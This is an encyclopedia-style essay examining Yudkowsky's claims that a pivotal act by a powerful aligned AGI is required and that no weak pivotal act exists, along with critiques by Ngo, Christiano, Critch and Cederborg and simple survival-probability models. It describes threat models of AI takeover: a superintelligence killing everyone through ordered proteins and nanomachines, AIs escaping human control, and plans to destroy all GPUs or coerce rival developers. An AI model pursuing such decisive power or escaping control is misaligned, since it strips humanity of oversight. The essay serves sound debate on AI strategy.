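# The pivotal-act requirement and the claim that no weak pivotal act exists

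## What the two claims say

In writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. The term comes from a debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do what capable humans do across most fields, and soon more. Some researchers expect an AGI to kill everyone if its builders fail to control its goals. If they are right, everyone is still in danger after one developer solves this problem for its own system, because a second developer can build an AGI without the solution. In the sense most important to this debate, a pivotal act is whatever the first developer does to stop the second from doing so.

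Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the idea its best-known statement in *AGI ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He published it on 5 June 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. In item 6, he claims that someone must perform a pivotal act with a powerful AGI that will not turn on its makers (the requirement claim). In item 7, he claims that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform one (the no-weak-act claim). Together, the claims imply that the necessary act requires an AI powerful enough to be dangerous.

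### The list and its standard of success

MIRI's reprint of *AGI Ruin* begins with Yudkowsky's apology that, having failed several times to write a well-organized list of reasons why AGI would kill people, he published a "poorly organized list of individual rants" rather than nothing. He answers his readers' various hopes of survival one at a time. He assumes two premises, which MIRI explains briefly in a later edition. Orthogonality is the thesis that intelligence can serve any goal, so a very capable machine need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that machines with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as gathering resources, improving themselves and keeping people from interfering. In items 1 to 3, Yudkowsky argues that AGI will not stop at human ability, that a sufficiently capable system could overpower humanity, and that its builders must get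 its goals right on the "first critical try", since a fatal error leaves nobody to correct it.

In the preamble, he says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for mathematical proof, or for a machine that shares human values exactly. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he writes. In this minimal sense, a system is aligned if people can use it for a large task without killing nearly everyone. He thinks that almost all of the difficulty lies in getting that far, and that a developer who managed it could probably push the risk below five percent with slightly more effort. He also thinks human science might well solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries. His complaint is about what developers are on course to achieve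 in time, on the first attempt that counts.

### Items 5, 6 and 7

Item 5 deals with an obvious way out, which is to build only feeble AI. In the text that MIRI reprints, Yudkowsky objects that people cannot "just build a very weak system" and "declare victory", because more developers will later be able to build a stronger one and one of them will do so. A system is passively safe when it is too weak to do great harm, whatever its goals. A sponge is passively safe, he points out, and building a sponge does not stop Facebook AI Research "from destroying the world six months later". He uses that laboratory, which belongs to the company now called Meta, as his stock example of the next developer to catch up. (Item 4, on the spread of chips and algorithms, supplies his reasons for expecting others to catch up at all.)

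People often ask him why developers do not use AI only for some task that seems safe. He answers that sometimes the task takes powerful cognition, so the system that does it is no longer passively safe. More often the task is safe but does nothing to constrain the next developer. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff.

Writers close to MIRI call the situation that item 5 describes the acute risk period. It is the time during which some developer could build an unaligned AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. Each year of that period has a hazard, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens that year, given that it has not happened yet. A weak AI can cure diseases and earn its owner a fortune without changing the hazard.

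In item 6, Yudkowsky writes that "we need to align the performance of some large task", by which he means a pivotal act that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI. This is narrower than improving humanity's prospects in general. The act must happen while "the number of actors with AGI is few or one", those actors must use an AGI powerful enough to carry it out, and the effect must be "strong enough to flip the gameboard". He therefore does not count aligning a weaker system as success.

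Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train and run most large AI systems. An AGI designs nanomachines, robots on the scale of molecules, which spread over the Earth, find the chips and destroy them. He has elsewhere specified that for this to count as a pivotal act, the machines would also have to keep anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, so that development stayed suspended until someone chose to let it resume. Destroying only the existing chips would cause a short and costly delay.

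He does not advocate burning all GPUs, for two reasons. The technical reason is that nanomachines at large in the open environment would be needlessly hard to align compared with other pivotal acts. The rhetorical reason is that all the pivotal acts he knows of lie outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can make in public without losing their standing, and he expects them to stay there. So he picked an act that he can honestly disown when somebody takes offence. He uses the example to show roughly how much power is needed, calling it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that stopping other developers would take. He says it has to be an overestimate because the smallest sufficient act would be the correct answer, and he could no longer deny proposing it.

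He also uses the measure to test other people's proposals for aligning AI, asking how anyone could use them to align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks many proposals fail at once, either because the system in question could not do anything so large or because a system that could would not be easy to align. The reader has to take the word "mild" on trust, because Yudkowsky names no smaller act that would be enough and does not estimate how far below GPU-burning the true minimum lies. If the gap is wide, the test rejects proposals that would have worked. The example also has a political implication, which he has acknowledged in part. Machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things, or threaten to, with little extra trouble. Their owner would be close to a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power to impose its will on all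 rivals, including states.

In item 7 he rejects the hope that something gentler would be enough, writing, "There are no pivotal weak acts." Such an act, as he describes it, would have to meet three conditions at once. The AI must be weak enough to be passively safe, the act must be powerful enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and people must be unable to do the same thing today without AI. He says nobody in his community has named such an act because "nothing like that exists".

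Yudkowsky argues that preventing every other AGI from coming into existence takes a great deal of power. The people who would have to be stopped do not want to be, and they are roughly as capable as the people who want to stop them, which is why nobody can solve the problem right now. An AI that could help would therefore have to work out what people could not, and Yudkowsky does not believe such a system would be weak enough to be safe. (He returns to this point in items 9, 11 and 30, which consider how such a system would have to run, how developers would train it and whether anyone could check its plans.) His example of an inadequate act is using GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released, to improve public debate on Twitter with scientifically literate arguments. He says this "will be cool" but will not stop Facebook AI Research six months later, or an open-source group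 a year later if somebody manages to stop Facebook.

Yudkowsky's time limit is six months in item 5, "six months or three years" in item 6 and a year in item 7. These are all estimates of how soon the next developer arrives. None of the three items settles the separate question of how long the protection has to last once it is in place.

### A guarded term

Seven years before the list, Yudkowsky had written up the term on Arbital, an online encyclopedia he used to explain alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more grandly than item 6 does, as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Such actions upset the current gameboard, either by securing a win for humanity or by making one drastically more likely.

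The entry labels the term "guarded", meaning that its author expected people to stretch it and asked them not to. In the case he had in mind, a funder worried about extinction offers grants for AI safety, but an applicant would rather write about robotic trucks and unemployment because he knows he can finish that paper. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but the paper is still only a small input among many, and the definition is meant to exclude such work.

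By contrast, Yudkowsky would count it as pivotal if a limited AI scanned the brains of fifty researchers and ran the copies at ten thousand times normal speed. The copies could still fail to solve alignment, but they could do a century of research in less than four days, and nothing else in the world would provide research of that kind.

He also illustrates this with a deck of cards in which the aces stand for superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for bad ones. A dealer turns over cards until an ace appears or some other card stops the game. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal, but one that makes the dealer one percent slower is not. Nor is a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent, although Arbital describes it as highly desirable. The illustration doesn't settle intermediate cases, such as a card that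 raises the chance from 50 to 65 percent.

Until November 2021, "pivotal" covered disasters as well as good outcomes. An AI that took over the universe counted as a pivotal event because it settled how things would turn out. This made simple questions hard to answer. The easiest pivotal act, for example, depended on whether destroying the world counted, since that looks much easier than achieving a good outcome. New readers were coming across the term at the time. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, an index of posts on the subject, dates a long conversation about alignment between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo to 15 November 2021. The next day an editor, with Yudkowsky's consent, restricted "pivotal act" to good outcomes and moved the bad ones under "existential catastrophe".

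Even after that change, the encyclopedia's sense of the term is broader than item 6's. The table compares some of the entry's examples with the narrower test of whether the event would by itself keep others from building an unaligned AGI.

| Event | Class on Arbital | Would it stop other developers by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing people until the best are significantly smarter than anyone now alive | Potential pivotal act | No |
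| A limited AI uploads human researchers and runs them at high speed | Potential pivotal act | No |
| A limited AI prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, perhaps temporarily | Potential pivotal act | Yes |
| A world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies | Borderline | Possibly |
| Curing cancer | Not significant in this sense | No |

The first row needs no AI, and the fourth is something states might attempt by political means. An argument that establishes item 6 or item 7 for the narrow sense does not automatically establish it for the wide sense.

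Others also worried about loose usage. Two days after the list appeared, a LessWrong writer who goes by Raemon published *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022). He suspected that most people had picked up the term from context and had never read the entry. He complained in particular that they used it for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter answered that a delay can be part of a pivotal act if somebody has a second plan that turns the extra years into lasting safety. Without that plan, the world faces the same hazard after the delay. Raemon agreed, and reported that when he had made this point to people who spoke of mere delay, it was new to them. He suggested that those who thought the whole idea misleading drop the term rather than water it down.

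MIRI also changed the wording of the list in its later edition. It replaced "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in items 6 and 7, and item 6 now begins "Success in AI alignment means aligning" the performance of the large task, instead of "We need to align" it. The new opening is harder to dispute because the writer can choose what success means. A critic could dispute the need by pointing to facts about rival developers and what else might restrain them.

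People and states might end or suspend the acute risk period through laws, agreements, deterrence and controls on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Anyone who hopes for this governance route needs to know what kind of obstacle the two claims present. Yudkowsky may be predicting what machines and rival developers will be able to do, in which case evidence can prove him wrong. He may be judging which strategy is best, in which case his strategy should be compared with the alternatives. Or the claims may be true because of how he defines "weak", "safe" and "pivotal".

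## Why every other developer would have to be stopped

Yudkowsky spread the parts of the requirement claim over the first seven items of the list and never wrote them out as a chain of premises. He also skipped some steps because he expected his readers to have worked through them already. In order, the argument goes as follows.

1. One unaligned AI above some level of capability is enough to kill everyone.
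2. The ability to build such an AI spreads to more developers, including ever weaker ones.
3. Some of those developers will fail to align their systems, or will not try.
4. If the leading developers hold back voluntarily, they delay the catastrophe without preventing it.
5. So something must prevent the others from building an unaligned AI.
6. Only a powerful AI can do that.

If all of this is true, the requirement claim follows. The AI used to stop other developers must itself be aligned, since otherwise it would be the fatal system in premise 1.

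The first four premises support the fifth, and someone who hopes to rely on treaties can accept all five. Premise 6 is the most important because it adds the claim that prevention requires AGI, but Yudkowsky argues for it only briefly.

### An earlier version

Yudkowsky had given most of this reasoning in a dialogue with Ngo, held on Discord in September 2021 and published that November. Ngo asked which AIs he had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky replied that once developers could build AGI and scale it to dangerous levels, he expected a period of three months to two years in which only a few of them had it. That was his best case, which assumed that people had already solved many other social problems.

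During this period the few could agree not to scale up their systems. Later, too many others would have code that destroys the world "if its intelligence dial is turned up", by which he meant running the same program on more GPUs and letting it search further. He said that before that happened, "somebody has to perform some feat" that saves the world, and that they would need the AGI to do it because "if it didn't require superintelligence, we could go do that thing right now".

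Ngo summarized the position as saying that whoever builds AGI first must align it to some extent, must not scale it past the point where their alignment techniques fail, and must perform a pivotal act that stops others from scaling that far. Yudkowsky objected only to Ngo's wording that the techniques "will" be inadequate, because he was not predicting that they would fail no matter what people did. Ngo offered to add "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky agreed that this fixed the problem.

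Ngo also objected that the whole approach "builds in doom by default". If every future without a pivotal act ends in extinction, someone who is merely unsure how things will go has to name an act that would work, while a pessimist doesn't have to name anything. Yudkowsky offered to discuss this. He said many people were optimistic because they thought less dangerous uses of AGI could save the world, and he disagreed with them about that. The two then set the matter aside to stay on one subject.

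### Whether one bad system is enough

For premise 1, Yudkowsky relies on a scenario that he regards as a lower bound on what a very capable AI could do. The AI gets internet access and emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins, which assemble into a tiny factory. The factory builds machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and enter people's bodies, and everyone dies at the same moment. He notes that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that they went quiet after the AI program AlphaFold 2 did it. That success removed an objection to one step, but it is not evidence that the other steps would work.

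The scenario also leaves out defenders. Premise 1 has to hold in a world where the leader already has an aligned AGI, and perhaps several other developers do too. If those systems could detect and defeat a hostile newcomer, nobody would have to stop every other developer in advance.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that good AGIs would fail to provide this defence in many scenarios. Attacking may be easier than defending, as when one person can release a disease but everybody must be protected from it. The owners of a good AGI may not trust it enough to let it act, and it may lack the resources. He doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The measures he thought might work were all extreme, and one was to prevent by force the creation of any other AGI. But he also listed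 a massive defence system, and friendly AGIs that defend the world without accepting human correction. Other developers would still exist under either of those two measures. Byrnes therefore supports the view that defence is hard, but his list leaves open whether prevention is the only answer.

### Item 4 and its exception

Item 4 contains most of the case for premises 2 and 4. In it, Yudkowsky answers people who ask why everyone can't just decide not to build AGI. He replies that "GPUs are everywhere" and that researchers constantly improve algorithms and publish them. He says that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. After that, he says, doing so will take a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, so weaker and weaker groups will be able to do it.

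He gives no calculation for his figures of five developers and two years, and measuring the gaps between rival developers could show that either is wrong. The direction of the trend is easier to defend, because chips become cheaper and more plentiful, and better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so a group that is far too small today may be large enough later without growing.

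Yudkowsky says that if all the powerful developers refrain together, this "just delays this time limit - it does not lift it", unless progress in both computer hardware and software comes to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth".

The exception is demanding because it requires progress to stop in both chips and algorithms. If governments froze chip technology while researchers went on improving algorithms, existing chips might eventually be enough to build a fatal system. If algorithm research stopped while chips kept improving, methods that only the richest companies can afford today would become affordable to many. The halt would also have to begin before the leading developer was able to build a fatal system, because it would not take away what developers already have.

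Still, the exception matters a great deal to the argument, because people might be able to bring about a worldwide halt without AGI, perhaps by controlling chips. If they could achieve and sustain it, premises 1 to 5 could all be true and premise 6 false. Yudkowsky therefore also has to claim that people cannot do this by themselves. His only support for that claim in item 4 is a remark about the state of cooperation in 2022, when some large developers had leaders who "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety". He again names Facebook AI Research.

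That remark also supports premise 3, since a developer who disdains the problem is unlikely to solve it. He thinks others will try and fail because each must get alignment right on its first critical try. He adds that developers face both a time limit and a single attempt, and that either would be frightening by historical standards even without the other.

Some people accept that restraint only delays the danger and still want the delay. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* replies to the many reasons people give for not trying. It counts a fall in funding and a shift of effort from risky projects to other work as ways of slowing dangerous AI, and neither requires every powerful developer to join a pact.

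### The arithmetic of many developers

A simple model shows how much the number of developers matters. Let *n* be the number of developers able to build a fatal system, and let *h* be the chance that any one of them releases such a system in a given year. Each developer gets through a year safely with probability 1 − *h*. If their failures are independent, the chance that all of them get through *t* years is

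(1 − *h*)^(*nt*)

Suppose there are six developers, the leader and the five others in item 4, and *h* is 5 percent. Five years then contain thirty developer-years of risk, and the world's chance of surviving them is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 percent. If somebody stops five of the six at the start, the exponent drops to 5 and the chance rises to about 77 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *h* and a different value would give very different results.

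| Years | Survival with six developers | Survival with one developer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 77% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% |
| 25 | less than 0.1% | 28% |
| 50 | less than 0.1% | 8% |

The model also reproduces Yudkowsky's point that restraint delays the hazard without reducing it. If all six developers pause for five years and then carry on as before, the 21 percent arrives in year ten instead of year five.

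Under any constant hazard above zero, the chance of survival falls to zero in the long run, even with one developer, but this may take a very long time. With one developer and a hazard of one in ten thousand per year, the chance of survival stays above one half for nearly 7,000 years. If the hazard instead falls fast enough, the chance of survival levels off above zero. Ngo's complaint about doom by default applies here, since anyone who holds *h* fixed assumes that nothing people learn or do will make them safer.

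The assumption that developers fail independently may also be wrong. If all six used the same alignment method and it had a hidden flaw, they would tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where either all of them fail in a given year or none does, six developers are no more dangerous than one, and the five-year figure is again 77 percent.

Developers are also unlikely to be equally careful. Suppose five have a yearly hazard of 1 percent and a sixth has one of 30 percent. The chance of surviving five years is about 13 percent. Stopping one of the careful developers raises it to 14 percent, while stopping the careless one raises it to 78 percent. An agreement among the careful five would achieve very little in this example. This explains why Yudkowsky keeps returning to the least cautious laboratory he can think of, and why he wants an act that stops *every* other developer.

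Making each developer safer would also reduce the total risk. If all six cut their yearly hazard from 5 percent to about 0.85 percent, the world would be as safe as if only one developer remained, with a hazard of 5 percent. A leader who had solved alignment could help by giving the others the solution. How much this helped would depend on whether they could and would use it, which is the subject of premise 3.

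### Why it would take a powerful AI

Yudkowsky bases premise 6 on the argument from item 7, that people know of no sufficient act they could perform by themselves. In the dialogue he added that a mind would have to be noticeably better than a human at designing nanotechnology to make a large enough difference. If human ability were enough, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people left alive to do the job directly.

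This argument rests on a failed search, so its strength depends on how good the search was. It also assumes that people will not later be able to do what they cannot do today. But Ngo thought that the first systems of roughly human ability would bring great wealth and scientific advances, and that people would then take AGI much more seriously. Yudkowsky expected this stage to last less than five years before somebody could make the systems powerful enough to destroy the world. Neither man tried to settle whether five years would be long enough for a frightened government to act, or far too short for an international agreement.

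Ngo suggested two more political acts. One was to monitor every possible AGI project well enough that the United States and China could collaborate without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. The other was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would scare the world's most important decision-makers into restricting progress.

Yudkowsky rejected both monitoring and persuasive arguments as ways to stop other developers. He said monitoring strict enough to work was not politically feasible, given how countries behave "in history books instead of fantasy", and a feasible amount would fail once the know-how had spread. He also asked what the AI was contributing, and why people weren't already doing it if it was possible, though he asked readers not to try because he thought it would backfire. He equated making the arguments compelling enough with superhuman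 manipulation, which he considered just about the worst thing to try to align an AI to do.

His first reply is a judgment about politics. He may be right, but his expertise in AI gives him no special authority on how frightened states behave, and he cites no particular case from those history books. The second reply is weaker. An AI that invents an irresistible speech is manipulating people, but Ngo had also included demonstrations and proofs, which can persuade people by showing them something true, as when a minister watches a system break out of its controls.

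Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed premise 6 only briefly in the dialogue, although it is the premise on which Yudkowsky differs most from supporters of the governance route. Ngo said that he felt less expert on geopolitics and less comfortable discussing it in public, and they went back to how minds work. Yudkowsky also asked readers of the transcript not to call any one point his main idea, since he explains at length whatever the other person doubts. So how little he said about premise 6 may reflect Ngo's interests more than his own.

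Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepts that humanity needs to change course. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asks readers to consider doing this through many acts by many people and institutions, which he thinks would be harder to coordinate but involve less extreme risks. If he is right, something must still change what the other developers do, but it need not be one developer's AI.

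### Pressure inside the winning project

Even if somebody stops every rival, the chance of survival in the table keeps falling, because the remaining developer can still make a fatal mistake. The hope is that a developer with no competitors can take as long as it needs, but Thomas Cederborg questioned this in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024).

Cederborg's story gives the winners almost every advantage. A group of people keep enhancing their own minds, and they try each new version of the method on only a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. They build a limited AI that uploads them into a computer, gives them unlimited time, keeps them sane and removes the threat from all competing projects. It also removes the risk that an AI they build will pursue a goal they didn't intend. They plan to launch a second, far more powerful AI, which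 Cederborg calls a sovereign, once they have decided what its goal should be. A majority can vote to launch it, and can also take the vote away from members whom the enhancement has harmed.

After the upload, the newest and most capable members realize that the latest enhancement has changed their values. The others could find out at any time and take away their votes. They can confess and hope for the best, or press for an early launch of a popular proposal that nobody has studied in depth. Cederborg thinks they might choose the launch and get their way, because an enhancement that helps people come up with important ideas probably also makes them more persuasive. They could truthfully tell the others that waiting is dangerous, since each new generation might hide a change in its values.

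Cederborg calls this internal time pressure. It is dangerous because the popular proposal may have a flaw, and the group's skill in building AIs does not guarantee that anyone will notice. He compares this to the moon landing, where putting a man on the moon took different skills from predicting what the project would do to society. His real example is coherent extrapolated volition, a goal Yudkowsky proposed, under which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Cederborg says that a prominent version would have given extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and that nobody noticed for years.

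A shorter scenario in the same post involves no enhanced minds. The limited AI answers to a large population of ordinary people, who can launch the sovereign if two thirds of them agree in a referendum. One side has enough votes today, but a minority with different values grows every year. The majority has a reason to launch while it still can, even if it would prefer more time to check for mistakes. This version is more convincing because it relies only on a motive that political parties already have when they expect to lose power.

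Cederborg admits that every detail makes his first story less likely. But he is arguing that research into which goals are safe should start now, and one plausible case is enough to show that there may be no time for it later. He gives no probability, and he does not argue that the winner could have left its rivals alone. His scenarios matter to the requirement claim because they show that reducing *n* to one may not lower the winner's own *h*, and could raise it for a while.

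He originally titled the post "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time", and the commenter johnswentworth objected to his use of the term, writing that "something which does not buy ample time is not a pivotal act". Another reader, Martin Randall, replied that it can be one, citing Arbital's example of the uploaded researchers, who might still fail to solve alignment. The guarded definition only requires an event to improve the odds drastically, and johnswentworth indicated that he agreed.

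Cederborg changed the title anyway, for a different reason. He did not want to imply that shutting down all rivals was a good event, because a shutdown could help somebody build an AI with a terrible goal, which he thinks could be worse than extinction. Another commenter remarked that people may be unable to know in advance whether an act would be pivotal. In that case, a developer deciding whether to stop everyone else would be guessing how it would behave after winning.

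## Whether it must be one act by one developer

The requirement claim combines three statements: that the acute risk period must end, that a single act must end it, and that an AI developer must perform this act with its own AI. People can accept the first and reject the other two. If a dozen governments each tightened their laws over ten years until nobody could build a dangerous system, the period would end without any decisive act. If the same governments signed one treaty that closed every large AI project, a single act might end the period, but no developer would have used an AI to end it.

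Yudkowsky's wording of the third statement is less restrictive than his examples. He wants the act to happen while one or a few actors have AGI, so several developers could carry it out together, although they would still have to use AGI. The term "pivotal act" doesn't itself require AGI. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, Mayer (2023) complained that many people equate a pivotal act with a dystopian plan to "deploy AGI to take over the world". One of his examples, which involves omniscient machine-learning researchers, has no monolithic control structure.

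### Christiano's case for many small reductions

Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, answered Yudkowsky's list in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. It contains 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, the latter "mostly stated without argument". Christiano shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm and thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also thinks a policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were unambiguous.

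In disagreement 5, however, he calls the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He says aligned AIs can reduce the danger in several ways, none of which has to be decisive on its own.

Aligned AIs can advance alignment research, which reduces the danger from every developer who adopts the results. In disagreement 7, Christiano predicts that AI will help to generate ideas, find problems in them and suggest changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he expects it to speed up alignment research greatly too. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who later reviewed his post, doubted that alignment research would keep up. She thought formal objectives might be much easier to state for AI research, which would make training data easier to produce. It is easy to measure whether a program runs faster, but hard to score a method for controlling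 a system that nobody has built yet.

Aligned AIs can also persuade other developers or their governments to hold back by demonstrating how dangerous an unaligned AI would be. Ngo had proposed similar demonstrations to Yudkowsky the year before.

Finally, aligned AIs can consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Christiano borrows the phrase from physics without explaining it, but it presumably covers things like insecure computers an AI could take over and easy profits it could collect. If aligned AIs have already secured the computers and made the profits, an unaligned AI that arrives later has fewer resources to grow with.

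A commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* gave three reasons why aligned AIs might leave much of this free energy untouched. People may not trust an AI enough to let it secure their nuclear weapons or improve itself, whereas an AI that has escaped control can act without their trust. Laws, borders and public opinion may also restrict what aligned AIs do. The commenter doubted, for example, that people would release nanomachines into the biosphere, harming wildlife and crossing national boundaries, even if that were the only defence against self-copying nanomachines. Finally, some of the free energy is useful only for goals that no human has, such as removing all the oxygen from the atmosphere. Defenders would have to prevent such an act, which may be much harder than performing it.

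These are good reasons to expect some hazard to remain. But Christiano claimed only that such measures could "greatly reduce the risk", so the objection doesn't refute his claim unless the remaining hazard is large or permanent.

### The missing step that Critch found

Critch argued against the third statement, that a developer must perform the pivotal act. In an earlier 2022 post, he described an argument he had heard from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were not joking. In this argument, AGI could cause human extinction if its makers do not align it very carefully. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

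Critch accepts both premises, though he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows" in the second. He denies that the conclusion follows. A group that has an AGI does not have to use it directly to shut down other projects. Even before it has one, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to neutral but influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI. Critch doesn't want to leave regulation to governments alone, and expects technology companies to contribute advice and infrastructure.

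He also thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware quickly in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, because these would do less damage to everything else than explosives. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build such weapons, partly because the plan alone would frighten their rivals.

Critch is right that the conclusion doesn't follow without another premise, that nobody else will stop the other projects in time. Yudkowsky supplies that premise by arguing that people can't stop them without AGI. Critch's objection therefore works against people who omit the premise, but it leaves a factual dispute with Yudkowsky about how outsiders would respond to evidence. Critch doesn't estimate how likely they are to respond well.

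Christiano is less optimistic about humanity's response to AI than Critch's argument requires. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence. A commenter on his post replied that early government responses had ranged from highly incompetent, as in the United States, to quite competent, as in Taiwan. The commenter estimated that a good early response was only one or two standard deviations better than the median, and concluded that a bad response to AI is not inevitable. Someone else objected that the pandemic was an easier test because governments had seen similar diseases before, cheap measures such as masks were available, and a virus cannot plan against the people fighting it. The first commenter answered that AI might threaten states themselves, which COVID-19 did not, and that this could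 make states more responsive.

Differences in how well countries respond help only if the countries that respond well include those where the leading developers work, but the commenter's example of a highly incompetent response was the United States.

### Sharing the work among many

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch illustrates his alternative with an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in different jurisdictions. He assumes for the sake of argument that the result would be enough, and admits that the idea needs many more details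 and improvements.

He also quotes Yudkowsky's argument for the no-weak-act claim and calls it correct. But unlike Yudkowsky, he concludes from it that any actor able to change the whole world alone is dangerous, so nobody should try to get the change from a single actor.

Replying in the comments, Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AGIs would have to rewrite the world's software to achieve it. He also asked who would run the global dictatorship that operated the emitters and watched every computer, and what violence it would use on countries that refused to submit. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such proposals are, and that it is easy to make one sound milder by leaving it vague.

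Other commenters discussed whether such a network could resist attack. One, who knew hardware security well, wrote that engineers can already build systems that are effectively impossible to hack by giving them fixed code, redundant hardware and very few inputs. Another doubted that this would help, because a program that looks for rogue AIs has to process many inputs and receive regular updates, and both give attackers a way in. The first commenter then pointed out that the network might fire because of a false alarm, or might target a machine in China or Russia.

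Spreading the work among many states helps with the last problem, since each could operate the emitters in its own territory, but it doesn't help with a state that refuses to take part. So Yudkowsky is right that somebody may have to use force in a pivotal process too. But his reply is about how gentle Critch's example would be, and doesn't show that a single developer has to carry it out.

### When the hazard keeps falling

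The arithmetic of many developers can show what a series of partial measures would have to achieve. There are again *n* developers, but instead of one fixed hazard *h*, each now has a hazard *h*₁ in the first year, *h*₂ in the second, and so on. If failures are independent, the world's chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − *h*₁)^*n* × (1 − *h*₂)^*n* × (1 − *h*₃)^*n* × …

If the number of developers is fixed and catastrophe is not certain in any year, this product stays above zero exactly when the yearly hazards add up to a finite number. For a small hazard *h*, (1 − *h*)^*n* is close to e^(−*nh*), where e is about 2.718, so the product over all years is roughly e raised to minus *n* times the sum of the hazards.

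Suppose there are six developers, each with a hazard of 5 percent in the first year that halves every year after. Each developer's hazards then add up to 10 percent over time. The chance of survival is about 74 percent after one year, 63 percent after two and 55 percent after five, compared with 21 percent after five years under a constant hazard. It eventually settles near 54 percent. No developer in this example stops another, and no year contains a decisive event.

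Halving the danger every year is hard, particularly while the systems become more capable. The long-run result depends heavily on how fast the danger falls.

| Time for each developer's hazard to halve | Long-run survival with six developers |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 54% |
| 2 years | 35% |
| 3 years | 23% |
| 5 years | 10% |
| It never falls | 0% |

Even if the hazard keeps falling, the chance of survival can still approach zero if the hazard falls too slowly. For example, if each developer's hazard is 5 percent in the first year, a half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum of the hazards grows without limit. The chance of survival is then about 41 percent after ten years, 21 percent after a hundred and 10 percent after a thousand, and it keeps falling towards zero. The same happens if the hazard stops falling at any floor above zero. The objection about free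 energy matters most here, because there may be such a floor if people will always forbid their aligned AIs to take some necessary defensive measure.

The number of developers may also change, and Yudkowsky expects it to grow. If the number doubles every year while each developer's hazard halves, the two changes nearly cancel. The chance of surviving five years is then 22 percent, almost the same as with six developers who never improve. So Christiano's approach works in this model only if developers become safer faster than their number grows, or if something keeps new ones out.

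A decisive act would still help. If somebody stopped five of the six developers at the start and the remaining developer's hazard halved every year, long-run survival would be about 90 percent instead of 54 percent. But if the remaining developer's hazard stayed at 5 percent, after about twelve years the chance of survival would be lower than with six developers whose hazard halves every year. In this model, a lasting chance of survival requires the hazard to fall fast enough but does not require a single act.

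### The dispute over a "wrong-way reduction"

Two readers of Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* argued about whether people should think in terms of pivotal acts. One wanted people to drop the term because it artificially divides actions into pivotal and non-pivotal ones and encourages people to look for heroic ones. This critic called the concept a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. In the critic's view, inventing nanobots that destroy GPUs is a better-defined problem than reducing the risk from AI, but a harder one. The critic also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

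The other reader defended the concept, writing that AGI destroys the world by default and that various deliberate actions could prevent this, but that no "smooth and continuous process" leads from 2022 to a very good future. The defender argued that the lack of precedents proves little, because AGI is new and has its own causes and effects. The defender also denied that the tidy problem is harder, arguing that describing a concrete sequence of events lets people see the difficulties, while staying vague makes them more optimistic without giving them a reason to be.

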